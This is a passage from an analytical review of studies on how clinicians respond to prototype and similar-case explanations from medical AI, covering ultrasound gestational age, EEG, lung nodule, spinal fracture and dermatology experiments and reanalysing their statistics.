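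One of those causes could be unusually poor results in stage 2. Errors varied less between participants in stage 3 (a standard deviation of 4.2 days) than in stage 2 (6.6 days). These figures and the spread of the ten changes imply a correlation of about −0.8 between a participant's error in stage 2 and the later change, so the participants with the largest errors tended to improve the most. They had the most to gain from explanations, but part of this pattern would appear even without explanations, because an unusually poor result tends to be followed by a more typical one.

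This correlation also qualifies one of the paper's conclusions. The researchers concluded that nothing known before the end of stage 3 was a good predictor of who would benefit. The characteristics they examined included age, experience and questionnaire answers, but not the size of a participant's error in stage 2.

### The order of the stages

Every participant did the stages in the same order, so practice, boredom and memory could have affected the comparison between stages 2 and 3. There are good reasons to put the unaided stage first. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes a study of chest X-rays that also began without AI and ended with the most informative display, so that help in one session could not influence a later session with less help. But that study left at least a month between sessions and varied the order of the two middle conditions.

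A gap of 24 hours is short by the usual standards. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* cites a recommendation of at least two weeks, because people can remember cases, especially difficult ones, for a long time. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* gives at least a month as a common interval and recommends a random order to reduce learning effects. However, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found four studies with no gap, in which readers gave an answer and then revised it after seeing the AI's result.

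Memory could have distorted the result in either direction. Clinicians who remembered their answers from the day before might have repeated them, which would hide an effect of the explanations. Clinicians who had seen the network's estimates twice might have learned how a 20-week head differs from a 30-week one, which would look like an effect of the explanations. A control group that repeated stage 2 without explanations would separate these possibilities.

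The order matters much less for the first step, because practice alone would not explain why participants moved about two-thirds of the way to the model's estimates or why their agreement with it doubled. At least for this task, the benefit of the predictions is therefore much better established than any effect of the explanations.

### Opinions collected afterwards

Nicolson and colleagues found that participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be the ones whose errors fell (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). They suggest that participants could tell when the explanations helped or hindered them. If this is right, a hospital could let clinicians decide whether to see explanations.

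The evidence for it is weak. The researchers asked for these opinions after stage 3, so the answers cannot show that a favourable attitude led to better use of the explanations. A clinician who found the last stage easier for any reason, including practice, might have credited the explanations.

The correlation was also the strongest of many. In their supplement, Nicolson and colleagues compared 47 factors with the change in error, and only three had p-values below 0.05. If none of the factors mattered, chance alone would produce about two p-values that low on average. A common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about 0.001, which none of the factors reached.

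### How far the task resembles practice

Nicolson and colleagues point out that people doing an unfamiliar task may be more likely to follow advice, and they were surprised that participants did not follow the model more often. In ordinary practice, a sonographer would have a measurement to compare with the network's estimate. That might reduce reliance on the network, but it would also help the sonographer spot its mistakes.

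With a more accurate network, explanations would matter mainly for recognising the rare scans on which it fails. In a seminar summary from the University of Oxford, Elizabeth Bradburn, joint first author of the study, describes an algorithm that estimates gestational age from appearance alone, with an average error of 3 days in the second trimester and 4 in the third. It outperforms the usual measurements, and a clinician who is off by more than three weeks when judging by eye would rarely improve on its estimate.

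### The researchers' explanations

Nicolson and colleagues think that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match the way they judge age by eye. The complaints of participants 5 and 7 fit this idea, but misplaced boxes or poor matches could also explain them. In the first stage, participants marked the regions they relied on, which allows a more direct test. If the mismatch matters, the explanations should help participants most on scans where their regions overlap with the network's.

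The researchers also suggest that the format was hard to use. No participant reported having used heat maps to analyse images before, and clinicians usually reason from measurements and landmarks rather than visual resemblance. Working out what the display meant may have taken effort away from judging the scan. The researchers did not measure mental effort and say they cannot confirm this explanation.

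The researchers would rather find a format that affects all clinicians in a similar way than tailor explanations to each one. This could involve, for example, linking matches to diagnostic guidelines, simplifying the display or training people to read it. They also want regulators to test explanations on the people who will use them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, and the researchers warn that explanations meant to help with this may make some users perform worse.

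Training could make a large difference, because the participants had very little experience with the explanations. They spent about 21 minutes on all 65 scans in the third stage, an average of 19.6 seconds per image. The results therefore describe clinicians' first reactions. Sonographers who used the network for months might learn which matches to trust, or they might stop looking at them.

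## Other studies of clinicians using case-based explanations

A study can measure what an explanation adds only if clinicians see the same prediction with and without it. Comparing unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both a prediction and an explanation measures only the combined effect. The gestational-age study could separate the two effects because clinicians saw the prediction alone in its middle stage. The prediction alone accounted for 85% of the total reduction in error.

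Most research on clinicians and AI lacks that middle stage. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that they typically compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI. Explanations or displays of uncertainty were a prominent part of the design in 53 of the studies. The reviewers counted 38 that reported benefits from heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores. They also counted 22, some of them also among the 38, in which the format mattered because some explanations increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

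### Reading brain waves with ProtoPMed-EEG

The most favourable result for prototypes comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to detect seizures that have no visible signs. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a network that classifies recordings as seizures, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other".

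Each of its prototypes represents a whole 50-second recording, so the network needs no heat map or box to show where a match lies. The backbone turns each ten-second piece into 255 numbers and joins the five sets into one vector of 1,275. The similarity score depends on the angle between this vector and the prototype. Of the 45 prototypes, 30 belong to a single class. The other 15 each belong to a different pair of classes, because neurologists suspect that seizures and seizure-like patterns form a continuum.

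ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black-box network that supplied its starting weights. Its AUROC was 0.85 on recordings from another hospital. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must still work out which properties of two recordings, such as the height of the waves or the distance between peaks, made the network score them as similar. A successor, ProtoEEG-kNN, also explains its answers by showing similar past recordings.

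Eight people completed the user study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, and none was an EEG expert. After basic training, they classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. The researchers randomised which came first and shuffled the recordings between the two rounds.

With assistance, participants saw the recording, one prototype that the network scored as similar, and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class. This was simpler than the network's full interface, which shows three prototypes, their contributions to the class score and a map of related recordings.

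Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. Participants recognised 45% of the seizures without assistance and 65% with it. They also took longer, an average of 32 seconds per recording instead of 25. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, an earlier version of the paper, list each person's results:

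| Participant | Stage with AI | Without AI | With AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Second | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Second | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 4 | First | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 5 | Second | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 6 | First | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | First | 56% | 67% | 11 |
| 8 | Second | 52% | 79% | 27 |

The improvement is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The eight gains average 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 32. The researchers report that every participant improved significantly, but they used one-sided tests. In a two-sided test, participant 7's gain would not be significant (p = 0.09).

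Practice explains little of the improvement with AI. People who had AI in the second stage scored an average of 27 points higher with it than without it, and those who had it in the first stage scored 20 points higher. If practice helped both groups equally, it added about 3 or 4 points and the AI added about 23 or 24.

### What the EEG study leaves open

No stage showed the bar chart without the prototype, so the study could not separate the prototypes' effect from that of the probabilities. A participant could have benefited from the network by choosing the class with the tallest bar, without looking at the prototype. If the prototypes had produced the same share of the gain as the explanations did in the gestational-age study (15%), they would have added less than 4 of the 24 points. Their share could also be much larger, for example if participants would have ignored the probabilities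 without a recording to compare.

The participants' comments are also inconclusive. One praised the prediction, writing, "It is useful to have the probabilities". Another thought the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings.

The choice of recordings favoured the network. The researchers selected recordings on which experts largely agreed, although two experts chosen at random agree on only 52% of recordings in the full collection. This made the correct answers more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the recordings that the network gets wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about ambiguous recordings or mistaken predictions, where a clinician would most need an explanation.

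Dropout may have inflated the average. The researchers invited 13 people, of whom eight finished both stages and two finished only the first. Those who found the system unhelpful may have been less willing to continue. But all eight who finished did better with assistance, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

All seven participants who answered a final survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with AI, but their scores show little sign of lasting learning. Without the AI, the three people who had used it two weeks earlier averaged 49%, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used it, a difference that means very little in groups this small.

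### Radiologists and wrong predictions

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with and without explanations, and deliberately included many wrong predictions. Six radiologists at a German university hospital judged whether lung nodules (small growths) on CT scans were malignant. Four had more than nine years' experience, and five assessed such nodules daily.

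The network, Proto-Caps, learns prototypes for attributes that radiologists already use, such as how round a nodule is or how spiky its edge looks. Its explanation scores each attribute from 1 to 5 and can include an example nodule for each. The radiologist therefore knows which property a match is supposed to show, which an ordinary ProtoPNet doesn't reveal.

The 36 nodules were divided equally among three formats:

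- the predicted malignancy alone
- the prediction with attribute scores
- the prediction with attribute scores and prototypes

In each format, half the predictions were wrong. An answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the true rating on a five-point malignancy scale.

When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the fullest explanation. When it was wrong, attribute scores made little difference to their accuracy, but adding prototypes lowered it. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with fuller explanations, but their confidence in correct ones stayed about the same. The prototypes seem to have made the network more persuasive without helping the radiologists recognize when it was wrong.

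This evidence is suggestive at best. Gallée and colleagues show the accuracies as box plots and report no significance tests. Each radiologist saw only six wrong predictions per format, so one answer changes a radiologist's accuracy on them by 17 percentage points. Each format also used different nodules, so a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. The radiologists worked from a single two-dimensional image without the patient's history, which may have made them easier to sway.

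The network's reported accuracy is 93%, far higher than the 50% in the study, and the overall effect of prototypes depends on this accuracy. If prototypes raised a radiologist's accuracy by 5 points when the network was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong, the net effect would be a loss of 2.5 points at 50% network accuracy and a gain of about 4 points at 93%. But the patients harmed would be those whose scans the network had misread, and the radiologist is their main safeguard.

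The radiologists' opinions did not reflect this danger. Three of the six said the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and four said the prototypes made their work easier. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of what to look for.

Other research on examples is more encouraging. Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues, using text and tabular data, in which examples gave people better signals that a prediction was unreliable than feature-based explanations did. People may more easily notice a poor match between two texts than between two nodules.

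### Tracing a result from a systematic review

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary of how clinicians respond to explanations. It covers 51 studies, with a median of ten clinicians per study. Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 studies and examples in 11. The reviewers conclude that examples produced the most consistently positive results.

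The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The review's leading example-based study had 118 participants, but they were medical non-experts, according to its title. The study compared heat maps with counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the network's answer. It did not test prototypes or real past cases. The review also omits the gestational-age study and ProtoPMed-EEG, the latter because EEG is not medical imaging.

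*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with similar cases. Ud Din and colleagues call this increase significant, but the original paper gives a p-value of 0.53.

In the original study, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. For each X-ray, the doctor gave a first diagnosis and then saw three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's first diagnosis and one had the opposite. The doctor then gave a final answer. The system gave no prediction, because the researchers wanted doctors to keep thinking for themselves.

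The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers:

| First answer | Final answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 222 |
| Wrong | Correct | 11 |
| Correct | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

As in the gestational-age study, the published test treats paired results as independent. A paired test comparing the 11 improvements with the 5 mistakes gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still not significant. This paired test doesn't account for the possibility that several changes came from the same doctor.

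The review's wording may come from another part of the paper, where Cabitza and colleagues calculate a measure called technology impact and describe it as significantly positive. That description is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table, which give an ordinary odds ratio of 1.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 1.71, so it includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Even a significant gain would not have shown that the similar cases caused it, since doctors might correct some mistakes just by looking at an X-ray again. The system also always showed two cases that matched the doctor's first answer and one that did not, which may have encouraged doctors to keep that answer and could have hidden a benefit.

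In the same study, the six residents (doctors in specialist training) rated the similar cases as more useful than the ten specialists did, even though six of the specialists became more accurate and none of the residents did.

The doctors in this study saw no prediction, so they could not have accepted a wrong one, but the review still counts the study as evidence that similar cases can protect clinicians from over-reliance. A later experiment by Cabitza's group comes closer to testing for that protection. Its ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy was better than with a single prediction.

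### What the wider record adds

A more general problem with the review's count of positive results is that it may credit explanations with gains that came from predictions. The review lists 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions as positive. In one of its two main examples, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant. The review notes this elsewhere, yet still uses the full increase from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of what explanations can do.

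This pattern closely resembles the gestational-age result, although this study used heat maps and had more than three times as many participants. The heat maps also prompted some harmful changes, as 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed after seeing one became wrong.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept mistakes. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect, and one, the lung nodule study by Gallée and colleagues, had mixed results. Overall, about 60% of the studies were at high risk of bias, partly because the reviewers put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in that category.

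### Similar images of skin disease

The largest recent study of similar images compares them with a prediction alone. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. Participants judged photographs of skin disease with help from AI. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists the four formats:

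- a prediction with a confidence level
- a prediction with similar images
- a prediction with a heat map
- a prediction with a written explanation from a large language model

The physicians did best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, so similar images did not improve on it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives figures for two of the formats: physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant. The evidence therefore suggests no clear benefit from explanations, but does not establish that they did harm.

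The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues suspected a similar effect but did not test for it. The skin study shows that such an effect is possible, though it used written text instead of prototypes.

Lay people responded differently from physicians. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the written explanation. When it was right, the written explanation helped them more than similar images did. DHInsights describes physicians as much better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement, so results from lay participants, such as those in HIVE, may exaggerate how easily an explanation would mislead a doctor.

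HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. In the gestational-age study, participants judged every scan unaided first, which may have made them less willing to follow the network.

### Comparing the studies

The table includes the gestational-age study for comparison.

| Study | Users | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
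| Nicolson and colleagues | 9 sonographers and 1 obstetric registrar | Gestational age, 65 ultrasound images | Same prediction with and without prototypes | Error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days, not significant |
| Barnett and colleagues | 8 clinical staff, none an EEG expert | Six EEG patterns, 100 recordings | No help against prediction with prototype | Accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, significant |
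| Gallée and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Malignancy of 36 lung nodules | Prediction alone, with scores, or with scores and prototypes | With prototypes, better when the network was right and worse when it was wrong; no significance test |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 16 orthopaedists | Spinal fractures, 18 X-rays | Before and after similar cases, with no prediction | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, not significant |
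| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Skin disease | Prediction alone or with one of three explanations, including similar images | Best with prediction alone |

The EEG and gestational-age results are similar when the same comparison is made, although the EEG result looks much better. With both a prediction and prototypes, the EEG participants' share of wrong answers fell from 53% to 29%, a reduction of 46%. In the gestational-age study, the average error fell by 39% between the unaided stage and the last stage. This comparison is rough because the measures differ, but the apparent conflict may come mostly from the missing prediction-only stage.

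Prototypes could also have worked better for EEG. The EEG participants were not experts, so a typical example may have taught them what a pattern looks like. They also compared one whole recording with another, whereas the sonographers had to interpret four pairs of images with heat maps and boxes that sometimes seemed misplaced. Testing this would require showing the EEG participants the same bar chart with and without the prototype.

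The studies that kept the prediction available in every format had more similar results. Neither the gestational-age study nor the skin study found a clear average benefit from showing clinicians similar images. One possible reason, suggested by the lung nodule study, is that an explanation can help when the prediction is correct and hurt when it is wrong, so the effects partly cancel.

In the gestational-age study, over-reliance instead fell slightly when participants saw the explanations. The two studies' results may differ by chance, but their designs also differed. Half of the lung network's predictions were wrong, while the gestational-age network made mostly small errors and a few large ones. The lung explanations also used terms that radiologists use every day, whereas several sonographers found the gestational-age explanations confusing. A confusing explanation may be less likely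 to persuade someone of a wrong answer.

The studies also disagree on whether clinicians can tell when explanations help them. In the gestational-age study, the clinicians who liked the explanations tended to be the ones who improved, although they gave their opinions afterwards. Among the orthopaedists, the group that valued similar cases more was the one that did not benefit. A hospital that let clinicians choose their own display would therefore need to check their accuracy as well as their satisfaction.

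All of these experiments measured early reactions to an unfamiliar tool. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the explanations or gradually stopped looking at them.
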